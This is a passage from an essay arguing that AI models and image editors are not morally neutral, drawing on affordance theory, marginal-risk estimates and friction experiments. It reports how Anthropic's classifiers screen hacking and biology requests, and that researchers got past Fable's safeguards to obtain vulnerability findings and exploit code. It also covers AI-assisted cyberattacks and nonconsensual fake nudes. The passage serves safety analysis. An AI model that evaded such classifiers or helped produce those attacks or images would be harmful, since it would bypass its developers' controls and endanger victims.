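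Klenk thinks enabling an action can be good or bad for its own sake, whatever people go on to do. His comparison with truthfulness gives this only limited support. We may admire a truthful person who has never been tempted to lie, but we admire that person's character, and a rifle has no character. The obvious reason to object to a rifle's making killing easy is that people will probably be killed. If that is the only reason, the rifle's badness depends on its likely effects, and the example doesn't show that artefacts have value for their own sake. An engineer has the same reason to worry about what a product makes easy either way.

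### A rifle, a rifle in space and a spoon

Klenk's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle. It gives many people the ability to kill easily, meaning that someone who decides to kill with it has a significant chance of succeeding. We have moral reasons to oppose this ability, so Klenk concludes that the rifle is morally bad. His conclusion doesn't depend on what its inventor wanted or what most of its owners do with it.

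Suppose somebody launches an AK-47 into empty space, where no human will ever touch it again. It could still kill if someone were there to fire it, so it still has the affordance, but it seems odd to call it as bad as a rifle in a crowded city. Strictly speaking, spoons afford killing too. Klenk mentions a comic film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a man kills his victim with a spoon over many years. If affording killing were enough to make an object bad, almost every solid object would be bad, and Pitt would be right to complain that artefacts would have too many values to be worth mentioning.

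Klenk answers by grading affordances according to normal users and normal circumstances. He suggests three questions about an artefact and an action:

- How many people gain the ability to do it?
- How likely are they to succeed, in normal circumstances, if they try?
- How normal are the circumstances in which they would succeed?

The rifle on Earth scores high on all three questions. The rifle in empty space has the same affordance but plausibly no longer has bad value, because space is not a relevant place to judge it. Nearly everyone owns a spoon, but hardly anyone could kill with one except in absurd circumstances.

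The questions also apply to an image editor. Without content filters, it lets almost anyone with a phone try to make a convincing fake, and they will probably succeed. They need only something as ordinary as a photograph of a colleague. With a pencil, only a few skilled artists could do the same. Comparing Grok to a pen seems more apt than it is because both can be described as tools for making pictures.

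The weak point is the word "normal". Klenk accepts that nobody is likely to define it without relying on value judgements, and he lets people's practical interests determine what counts as normal. That gives a company some room to argue that undressing strangers is not a normal use of its editor. But Klenk's question is about normal circumstances, and people can have abnormal purposes in normal circumstances. Few people who own a kitchen knife want to stab anyone, for example, but someone who did could use it that way in an ordinary kitchen.

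### Ability and invitation

Klenk introduces affordances as properties that make particular actions likely. He later restricts this, saying that an affordance makes an outcome more likely provided that the person is already aiming at it. His example is a paved road, which enables people to cycle but doesn't necessarily make anyone more likely to get on a bicycle.

These are different claims. The probability that a user carries out an action on purpose is the probability that they form the aim, multiplied by the probability that they succeed given that aim:

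P(action) = P(aim) × P(action, given the aim)

The restriction limits affordances to the last term and excludes anything else that raises the total. Klenk needs it to keep affordances objective, for the same reason that Gibson's postbox has to afford posting letters even on days when nobody has written one. Yet he closes by advising engineers to measure which actions an artefact makes likely in a given context and then judge whether those actions are desirable. Following that advice would mean measuring the total, including any effect of the artefact on people's aims.

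The restriction overlooks designs that give people aims they didn't arrive with. Suppose two image editors have the same model, filters and price. One opens on an empty box. The other opens on a feed of popular edits, many of which show celebrities stripped to their underwear. A man who arrives wanting a fake nude is equally likely to get it from either, so Klenk's three questions have the same answers for both. But the second editor will also suggest the idea to people who came for ordinary edits, such as brightening a grey sky.

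An invitation is a design's effect on whether a user comes to want or try an action, as distinct from whether the user could do it. A design can offer an ability without much invitation (a dangerous function hidden in a menu) or an invitation without the ability (an advertisement promising fakes that the product can't make). The no-influence claim is false if either affects how many people misuse a tool. A defender who shows only that users could have made the same pictures elsewhere has addressed ability but not invitation.

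### How lower costs change decisions

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues that a technology can change what people do without changing what they want. He attacks what he calls the value-neutrality thesis, though it is mainly about users and consequences rather than values in artefacts. According to the thesis, an invention can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences or decent users act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation merely for having it, like wanting an innocent person to suffer. Even gas chambers might count as neutral by this standard, because nobody would have built them if there were no vicious people.

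In Morrow's model, an invention reduces the money, time, effort or emotional strain it takes to reach some goal. He imagines Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. She prefers Broadway to her local theatre, but not by enough to justify six hours of travel. When a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, she starts going to Broadway. Her tastes haven't changed, and nobody has forced or manipulated her.

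The same thing can happen with worse results in fishing. Overfishing a large fishery is hard with traditional methods but easy with industrial ones. Each crew gains by catching more, and once the others are taking too much, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the stock. Ordinary people who want to earn a living can thus ruin the fishery they all depend on. Morrow uses television to illustrate a different problem. Watching it is immediately pleasant, while the benefits of learning an instrument or attending a community meeting come later, and most people give too much weight to the present.

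One could object that selfishness and impatience are vices, so bad preferences are to blame after all. Morrow replies that morality does not require people to keep making sacrifices that achieve almost nothing, and that a thesis which holds only in a world of saints is of little interest. The IEET essay partly disagrees, arguing that a fisherman who understands how overfishing works, and knows he is adding to it, deserves some censure. That seems right, but the censure should be mild if his own restraint would save no fish. In any case, his fault does not explain why the stock collapsed when it did, since fishermen were presumably no less selfish before they had industrial nets.

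Morrow's main argument does not cover the man who wants a fake nude of his colleague, since that preference is vicious. But he suggests how to extend the model to people with mixed motives, by subtracting a penalty for conscience whenever someone acts unethically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture is worth 10 units to the man, and that we subtract 6 for the work of making it and 7 for his conscience. He would end up 3 units worse off, so he doesn't make it. If an AI editor reduces the work to 1 unit, he ends up 2 units better off and makes the picture.

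Among people who value the picture at 10, the new editor changes the behaviour only of those with a conscience penalty between 4 and 9. They have a bad wish and a real but limited reluctance to act on it. People with a penalty below 4 would have made the picture with the old software, and people with a penalty above 9 will not make it even with the new editor. Defenders of a tool are thinking of the people below 4 when they say that bad people will always find a way, and of the people above 9 when they say that good people would never do such a thing.

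Friction uses the same mechanism in reverse, making an action harder but still possible. Morrow also thinks designers can sometimes predict which version of a product will have better effects. He imagines a website with information about political candidates. If it is hard to use, it will mainly help well-funded interest groups, because they will take the trouble to use it and most voters won't. An easier version would also help ordinary voters. Lower costs can also favour good behaviour. According to the IEET essay, cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce agreements such as fishing quotas.

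### Designs that change what people want

Morrow holds preferences fixed, but some designs seem to change them. Tollon discusses the microwave oven, which made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one and, in his view, led people to value eating alone more.

Tollon accepts Klenk's claim that affordances are objective but adds two ways people experience them differently. The first is how meaningful an affordance is to a particular person. A path through a forest may be just a way out to one walker and the way home to another. A glass of water affords drinking to everybody, but it attracts a thirsty person much more. The second is what Tollon calls force, which ranges from inviting to demanding and depends on psychological tendencies that most people share. He connects it with research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that affect what people choose. When British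 employers began to enrol workers in pensions unless they opted out, many more workers saved.

Tollon's example of force is less helpful than the theory. He says that an AK-47 and a handgun both afford lethal force, but that the AK-47 is more demanding because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, while a small handgun might be only for self-defence. If the designers' purpose makes one gun more demanding, Tollon has brought back the intentions that he and Klenk wanted to do without. The difference in lethality is also a difference in ability, so to show that the rifle has more force, he would need evidence that holding one makes people more inclined to shoot. The pension example is better because workers could join or leave under either arrangement and only the default changed.

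Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, applies the concept of affordances to systems that produce text and images. He argues that their most important affordance is "experience-as-real", meaning that they invite people to experience their outputs as if an agent with intentions or understanding had produced them. His opening example is a woman in a café who confides in a chatbot as if it were an old friend. She can do this without believing it is conscious, because coherent and responsive language is enough to trigger habits people have learned from talking to one another. Designers strengthen the effect with conversational interfaces, voices and apparent memory.

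Klenk expects this to affect how people behave. They may reveal more about themselves to a system that seems patient and sympathetic, or defer to its "judgements" as they would to a colleague's. If they treat it as a collaborator, responsibility for the result may become less clear. But he also thinks designers could help users think for themselves by making systems disclose the assumptions behind their answers.

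His use of the word has changed since 2021. An affordance is now something that makes a response natural and shapes how people are inclined to act, so the term covers what a design invites people to do as well as what it enables them to do. The new definition suits chatbots better, since the woman in the café probably did not set out to find a machine she could experience as a friend. But the 2021 argument that affordances are objective doesn't automatically apply to affordances in the 2025 sense.

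It is uncertain whether experience-as-real increases misuse. A man who asks for a fake nude and receives a friendly reply may take the reply as approval and feel that he and the editor made the picture together. But some people might be more embarrassed to ask something that seems like a person than to type the request into a search box. Klenk does not settle whether the affordance is good or bad overall, and the effect on abuse probably depends on how the system responds.

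### Counting misuse

Ability and invitation can be combined in a simple formula:

misuse = users × share who form the aim × share of those who try × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image editor has 1,000,000 users and 2% of them at some point want to make a fake nude of someone they know. If half of those 20,000 people try, and 80% of their 10,000 attempts succeed, they make 8,000 abusive pictures. If the company then adds enough friction to reduce the share who try from 50% to 30%, there are 6,000 attempts and, at the same success rate, 4,800 pictures. Misuse falls by 40%, although the editor's capabilities and its users' wishes haven't changed.

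Different design choices act on different factors:

| Factor | Invented value | Design choices that mainly affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | How the company releases the model, what it charges for access, age limits |
| Share who form the aim | 2% | Advertising, suggested edits, feeds of other people's pictures |
| Share of those who try | 50% | Extra steps, identity checks, warnings, a fee for each picture |
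| Share who succeed | 80% | Training data, trained refusals, filters, realism of the pictures |

Klenk's three questions cover the number of people with the ability and their chance of success. Morrow's model explains the share who try, and Tollon's idea of force applies to both the share who form the aim and the share who try. A company that reports only how often its filters block forbidden requests describes only the last row of the table. Because the factors multiply, carelessness about one can cancel progress on another. If the company in the example added the friction but also introduced a feed that raised the share who form the aim from 2% to 3.5%, the result would be 8,400 pictures, more than before either change.

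The factors are also not independent. Friction tends to put off casual users first, and those who remain may be more determined and more skilled. If their success rate were 90% instead of 80%, the 6,000 attempts would produce 5,400 pictures instead of 4,800. Whether people try again can also depend on whether they were refused or succeeded easily the first time. The formula counts one attempt per person, so it would need another factor to cover a man who makes fifty pictures. It also counts a picture he deletes the same as one he sends to the whole office. It covers only this editor, and some of the 3,200 pictures that friction prevented here may have been made with another one.

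## Does being usable for anything make a model neutral?

Unlike a speed bump, which is built only to slow traffic, a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its makers cannot list everything people will do with it. This gives defenders of neutrality an argument they don't have for bridges or benches.

According to this argument, the model has no intended use that could make it good or bad, because nobody built it for one particular use. Its good and bad uses also draw on the same abilities. For example, a model that can explain how a program works can help someone repair the program or break into it. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. It seems to follow that the model is neutral and that only the user, who knows those facts, can be to blame. Unlike the weak neutrality thesis, this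 argument doesn't depend on the good and bad uses cancelling out.

### What a model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend the point about missing facts with the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model is never shown, and nothing in the email's text is malicious. A model could therefore avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

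Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. They point out that most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are about biology in general. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model also can't detect whether an essay it is writing is somebody's homework. They compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can misuse. They want most defences placed outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming email.

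They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, so it can avoid making these images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They added that many developers think this refusal is justified even though it also blocks consensual images, while hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write emails.

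The correction weakens the argument for neutrality. Missing context can keep a company from separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which makes some decisions harder, but the company still has to decide how to handle the mixture. Granting every request is one of its options.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is largely a disagreement about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a similar division among engineers. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", judging a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. People who test the most advanced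 AI models work "upstream", checking for instance whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, regardless of what anyone later builds with the model.

Models also have access to more context than they did in 2024. An agent that researches the target, writes the email and builds the fake login page has the malicious part in its context. Attackers can still divide the work so that no single conversation reveals the plan, but the company may be able to connect the conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that it is easier to review an account with hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. The premise about missing context therefore applies more to the model than to the company that runs it.

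Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers profit from beneficial uses and so should morally bear some of the costs of harmful ones, although there is no good legal way to make them do so.

### One model, two products

The other weakness in the argument from generality is that a model with many possible uses need not make them all equally easy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, demonstrated this in 2026. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain important systems. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model.

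Fable 5 and Mythos differ mainly in their safeguards. Fable has classifiers, AI-based filters that screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. More than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. But Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers set to block requests outright and nobody trying to get around them. Fable is therefore about as useful as Mythos for fixing a spreadsheet but much less useful for attacking a hospital's network.

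Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones still in place. All these versions could do an enormous range of things, so we can learn little from that range alone about what any one of them makes easy.

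The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic says the same question can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. Its classifiers therefore block ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, even though many come from defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. To give defenders the model's full abilities, Anthropic relied on knowing who they were rather than inferring their intentions from their requests. Much of the protection was outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but people at Anthropic designed that protection too.

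Anthropic trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, so it is not quite right to defend neutrality by saying that the underlying model is neutral and only its packaging isn't. The public also never uses the model without its packaging, and selling it to everyone without classifiers would still have been a decision about what to make easy. The defense is stronger when a developer publishes the weights and other people choose the packaging.

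### Downloadable weights and marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights is the form of release most like selling a hammer, because the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards or suspend an abuser's account. A business that runs a downloaded model for customers can restore some of that control. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring every host, of open or closed models, to monitor and report misuse.

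They also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already create, given the defences people already have. Put as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 10,000 fake nudes a month with existing tools. A developer then releases a new image model, and the monthly total rises to 11,000, of which 6,000 come from the new model. The release added 1,000 images a month, since people would have made the other 5,000 with older tools. Critics overstate its effect if they blame it for all 6,000, and defenders ignore the increase if they dismiss the release because such tools already existed.

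Narayanan and Kapoor, working with a larger group, applied this test to open models. They found a low marginal risk for automatically detecting software vulnerabilities and a substantial one for making intimate images without consent. Each kind of misuse of a general-purpose model therefore needs its own estimate, and the estimates go out of date. The low estimate for detecting vulnerabilities is from early 2024. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so publishing the weights of such a model in June 2026 would probably have added a great deal of risk.

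A dispute over Fable that month also concerned marginal risk. Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and it restored Fable on 1 July. In its tests, many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. By this measure, the bypass had given users almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it still trained a new classifier, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases and also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

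One difficulty with marginal risk is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises abuse by 10%, abuse grows to about 2.6 times its original level, although each developer can truthfully say its own contribution was small. Another difficulty is that a marginal risk of zero would support only the no-influence claim, and only for that release.

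### Old attacks at lower cost

An estimate of marginal risk also goes wrong if it counts only new capabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the attackers' tools offered no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

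Attacking had become easier. The tools work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively, adjust immediately when an attempt fails and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes an exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The hacking software's makers originally designed it for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

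Showing that a model makes something newly possible requires finding a task that a given group of people could not do before, but showing that it makes a task easier requires only that the task now takes less time, money or skill. Someone who defends a model by saying that everything it does was already possible has not addressed the claim that it makes those things easier. In Morrow's account, making something easier is often enough to change what people do.

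The NCSC's finding is good evidence that AI made attacks easier, but weaker evidence of how much total harm rose. Some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. The agency also said that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so organisations that neglect security also make attacks easier.

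A week later the NCSC reported something closer to a new possibility. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Its earlier finding of "nothing new" can still be correct, because that was about the tools criminals were using that autumn and the test was about what the best models could do, but it would be a mistake to treat that finding as permanent.

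### Floridi's double charge

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* that every technology is "double-charged", with a pull towards good uses and a pull towards evil ones. People always design a technology with some values and uses in mind, so the two pulls never balance and the technology is never neutral. He thinks the pull towards good is much stronger in digital technology, including AI, and compares such technology to a Swiss Army knife rather than a bayonet. He regards harmful design and use as exceptions that should be corrected without stopping the technology itself.

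This seems a better description of a general-purpose model than either "neutral" or "dangerous". A model can be useful overall and still make some abuses much easier. The description also explains why designers matter, since they can strengthen one pull or weaken the other, as Anthropic did when it put classifiers around Fable. Floridi calls the design of any technology a moral act. He thinks companies that test chatbots or driverless cars on the public to see what happens are trying and failing to shift all responsibility onto users, partly through the small print.

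His claim about which pull is stronger is harder to assess. It is about digital technologies that are "properly designed", and a technology that did more harm than good would presumably not count as properly designed, so the claim is close to true by definition. If he means digital technology as people actually build it, he needs a way to compare very different effects, such as a thousand hours of saved office work and one woman's humiliation.

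The comparison may also vary by field and over time. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, on AI's benefits for security. Vulnerabilities are now easier to find and fix, and the project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand of them in one month. Yet David Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both sides use the same ability to find flaws, and the balance between them depends partly on how fast each can act on what it finds.

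Floridi also suggests that people who defend neutrality have often already chosen a technology's values and would prefer not to discuss them. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't refute the argument for neutrality, and it hardly applies to a philosopher like Pitt.

Floridi thinks that when values conflict, several designs may be equally good compromises, each giving up something that another protects. For example, a stricter classifier protects more potential victims but also obstructs more honest researchers. He wants designers to make such choices openly so that others can criticise them.

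### Leanings in default answers

A general-purpose model also has to fill in what users leave unspecified. A user who asks for a summary seldom says which values it should emphasise, so the result depends on the model's defaults. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from before developers did much to shape their models' answers, summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, as a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better.

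The study shows that training data can tilt a general-purpose model, but GPT-3 is too old for it to show which way current models lean. Small changes in a question's wording can also alter a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* describes a 2022 test in which Google's LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

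Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers cannot remove a model's leanings altogether, at least in politics. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and declining to take a side can help whichever side is already stronger. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe ways to get closer to it. A model might refuse a question, set out the reasonable views on it, or label its answer as biased. Each method has drawbacks. Refusing questions from only one side is itself a bias, and presenting every view equally may make weak views look as credible as strong ones.

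Treating neutrality as a matter of degree lets us ask how neutral a model is and about what. A developer has good reasons to want a model that is fairly neutral between political parties, but it would be a fault if the model were also neutral between a woman and a colleague who wants a fake nude of her.

### Copyright law's version of the argument

American courts have spent four decades deciding when the maker of a general-purpose product is liable for its users' copyright infringements. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces the rules through three Supreme Court cases. *Sony v. Universal* (1984) concerned the Betamax video recorder, which some owners used to infringe copyright and others used lawfully, to record a television programme and watch it later. The court made the argument from generality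 a legal rule when it held that Sony was not liable because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

In *Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that a product's lawful uses do not protect a company that encourages people to use it unlawfully. Grokster distributed software that let people share any kind of file directly with one another, but they mostly shared copyrighted music and videos. The court held Grokster liable because it had taken active steps to encourage infringement, such as marketing the software to users of Napster, a similar program known for the sharing of copyrighted music.

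In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that those customers were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment on 25 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026). The majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

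The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when users infringe copyright with their products. The ruling gives less help to a company that infringes copyright itself, and it does not change a separate rule for companies that profit directly from infringement and could have stopped it. The appeals court had cleared Cox under that rule because Cox's customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charged for each picture might find that defence harder to use.

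These rulings settle only who is liable for one kind of wrong. Under *Cox*, a provider can keep serving a particular customer it knows will infringe copyright without being liable for contributing to the infringement. This is tolerable partly because cutting off someone's internet connection also stops their banking, their work and the rest of the household's browsing. The maker of an image editor, by contrast, can refuse to create a fake nude of a user's colleague and still let that user brighten holiday photographs.

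## How friction and defaults change rates of online abuse

A company that wants its image editor to make fewer fake nudes can refuse to make them, but it can also ask users to confirm a request, charge for each picture, or keep pictures private unless the user chooses to publish them. Social networks, search engines and messaging apps adopted similar measures years before chatbots could make fake nudes of strangers, and some tested them in randomised trials. These trials are direct evidence on the no-influence claim because they assigned designs to users at random. The two groups started with much the same wishes, so any large difference in what they did must come from the design.

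### What counts as friction

Friction requires people to spend time, effort, money or attention before an action that remains possible. If the image editor shows an "Are you sure?" prompt, the man can click "Yes" and get his picture. A refusal is not friction, because it leaves him without the picture. If a moderator deletes the picture the next day, this removal limits how many people see it but doesn't stop him making it. Suspending his account is a punishment. Removal and punishment can still affect what people do beforehand if they expect them. A warning that the police can trace users takes only a few seconds to read, so most of its effect must come from reminding them of punishment.

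A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. Grok's automatic posting to X was one. A default adds a small amount of friction for anyone who wants something else, because they have to find the setting and change it.

Real measures often combine refusals with friction or warnings. WhatsApp will not forward a message to twenty chats at once, which is a refusal. But a user can reach all twenty by forwarding it several times, so the limit is friction for someone with that goal. Google shows a warning to people who search for child sexual abuse material and also filters such material out of the results. An experiment on the warning's wording therefore measures the effect of a message added to a refusal.

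### Why a small obstacle might work

In Morrow's model, friction works by making an action take more money or effort. That explains why a fee or a long form would put people off, but an extra click takes almost no effort. If an extra click changes what people do, friction probably also works in some other way.

Friction may give people time to reconsider. Someone who writes an insult in a rage may no longer want to send it ten seconds later. A prompt can also remind people of a norm they accept but weren't thinking about, such as not insulting strangers, or make them think they are more likely to get caught. Criminologists call this last approach situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime so that it seems harder or riskier to commit.

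Defaults also work through inertia, people's tendency to leave a setting alone because changing it is a nuisance or because they never learn that it exists. Users may also take a default as an endorsement, assuming the company recommends it or most people use it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people only need time, the wording of a prompt should hardly matter. If fear of the police is the cause, threatening messages should work best, but less well where users believe they can't be traced. If inertia is the cause, a default setting should protect people who don't care much about it but do little to restrain someone determined to change it.

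### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

In early 2021 Twitter (now X) tested a box that appeared when someone was about to send an offensive reply. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) describe the trial in *Reconsidering Tweets*. All three worked for Twitter, which also funded the research.

An algorithm estimated how likely each draft was to contain harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. A draft qualified for a prompt if it was a reply in English to another user and scored above a set threshold. To check the algorithm, five people judged each of 1,929 qualifying replies from before the trial, and for 95% of the replies, a majority of the five called the reply toxic. During the trial, the first time a user tried to send a qualifying reply, the researchers randomly assigned that user to see prompts or not. Over six weeks they enrolled 219,052 users, half in each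 group. The prompt showed the draft and asked whether the writer wanted to review it. The writer could then send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's average of 6.20. The total number of replies did not change measurably.

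Users changed or cancelled 31% of the prompted replies but sent only 6% fewer offensive ones, partly because most of the revisions didn't help. The researchers compared the drafts and final versions of 100 edited replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were worse. Some writers had changed nothing of substance, and others had replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks. Outside judges read a larger set of edited replies and found only 34% inoffensive. So for every 100 prompted replies, users cancelled 9 and edited 22, making about 7 of those inoffensive. Altogether, about 16 were either cancelled or made inoffensive.

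The other reason is that most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. People in the control group wrote about 2.06 replies each that qualified for one, but sent 6.20 that scored as offensive. The limit of two prompts a day may explain part of the gap. People in the prompted group wrote about 1.94 qualifying replies each, so the prompts also seem to have put some people off writing such replies in the first place. The two effects roughly add up to the measured result:

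(1.94 × 0.16) + (2.06 − 1.94) ≈ 0.43 fewer offensive replies per person

The measured difference was 0.40, or 6.4% of 6.20. The effect of a prompt on the replies it reaches is therefore larger than the headline figure of 6% but smaller than 31%.

The effect on later replies grew with repetition. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But people also became used to the box, cancelling 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that platforms would need to keep changing the wording or design. They also found that strangers answered the prompted group's replies offensively slightly less often (2.9% of the time instead of 3.1%), so the prompts may have spared other people some arguments.

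The trial is good evidence against the no-influence claim, at least for insults. The box carried no threat of a penalty and required one click, so perceived risk and effort probably explain little of the effect. The remaining explanations are the pause and the implied criticism, but the trial can't separate their effects because no group had to wait without also seeing the message.

### Showing people the rules

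In 2023, Reddit tested a different kind of prompt, called Post Guidance. Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and write many of their rules. Post Guidance checks a draft against these rules and tells the writer about a problem before the post goes up. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 97,616 users in 33 communities, each followed for 28 days.

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts survived the first day. Reddit's automatic moderator removed 35% fewer of their contributions, and other users reported their posts 9% less often. Yet human moderators removed about as many contributions as before. The researchers suspected that some people gave up on posts that broke the rules while others reworded them just enough to get past the automatic moderator, and that these two effects cancelled out. Consistent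 with this, among people who submitted something, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by human moderators. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because the feature itself influenced who submitted a post, but the evasion resembles the asterisks on Twitter. A prompt that explains what is wrong with a draft helps honest users fix it, but it also shows others what the filter detects.

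Most of the rules in such communities have nothing to do with abuse, so the 35% does not estimate how much harassment the feature prevents. The evidence on norms and hostility is more modest. In an earlier experiment by J. Nathan Matias, posting the rules at the top of discussions in Reddit's science community made newcomers more likely to follow them. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports an experiment on an independent social platform in which prompts about norms reduced the odds of toxicity in posts by roughly a tenth. The prompts had no significant effect on comments, and there was little toxicity to begin with.

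Talking to people after they have been abusive may be less effective than interrupting them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 893 participants from seven large Reddit communities, in which people who had recently posted toxic comments were invited to discuss them with an AI chatbot. Over the following month, their toxic behaviour did not change significantly compared with a control group. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Twitter's 6%, so it does not show that such conversations are useless. But a chatbot conversation takes far more of a user's time than a box with three buttons, and there is so far no sign that it does more good.

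### Warnings about illegal sexual images

Insults are often impulsive, but looking for illegal images or handing over a sexual picture of a girlfriend may involve more intention. The criminologist Jeremy Prichard and several colleagues have tested whether warnings still work in such cases. They couldn't ethically offer real illegal material, so they built a fitness website for young men and placed advertisements on it for pornography sites that didn't exist. The men didn't know they were in an experiment. Some of those who clicked on an advertisement went straight to the fake site's entry page, while others saw a warning first. The researchers counted how many in each group tried to enter.

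In two of the trials, the advertisement offered "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in for child abuse material. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) compared four warnings. Warnings that police could trace the visitor's internet address, or that the pornography might be illegal, worked better than warnings about harm to viewers or victims. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found that an offer of confidential help also turned men away.

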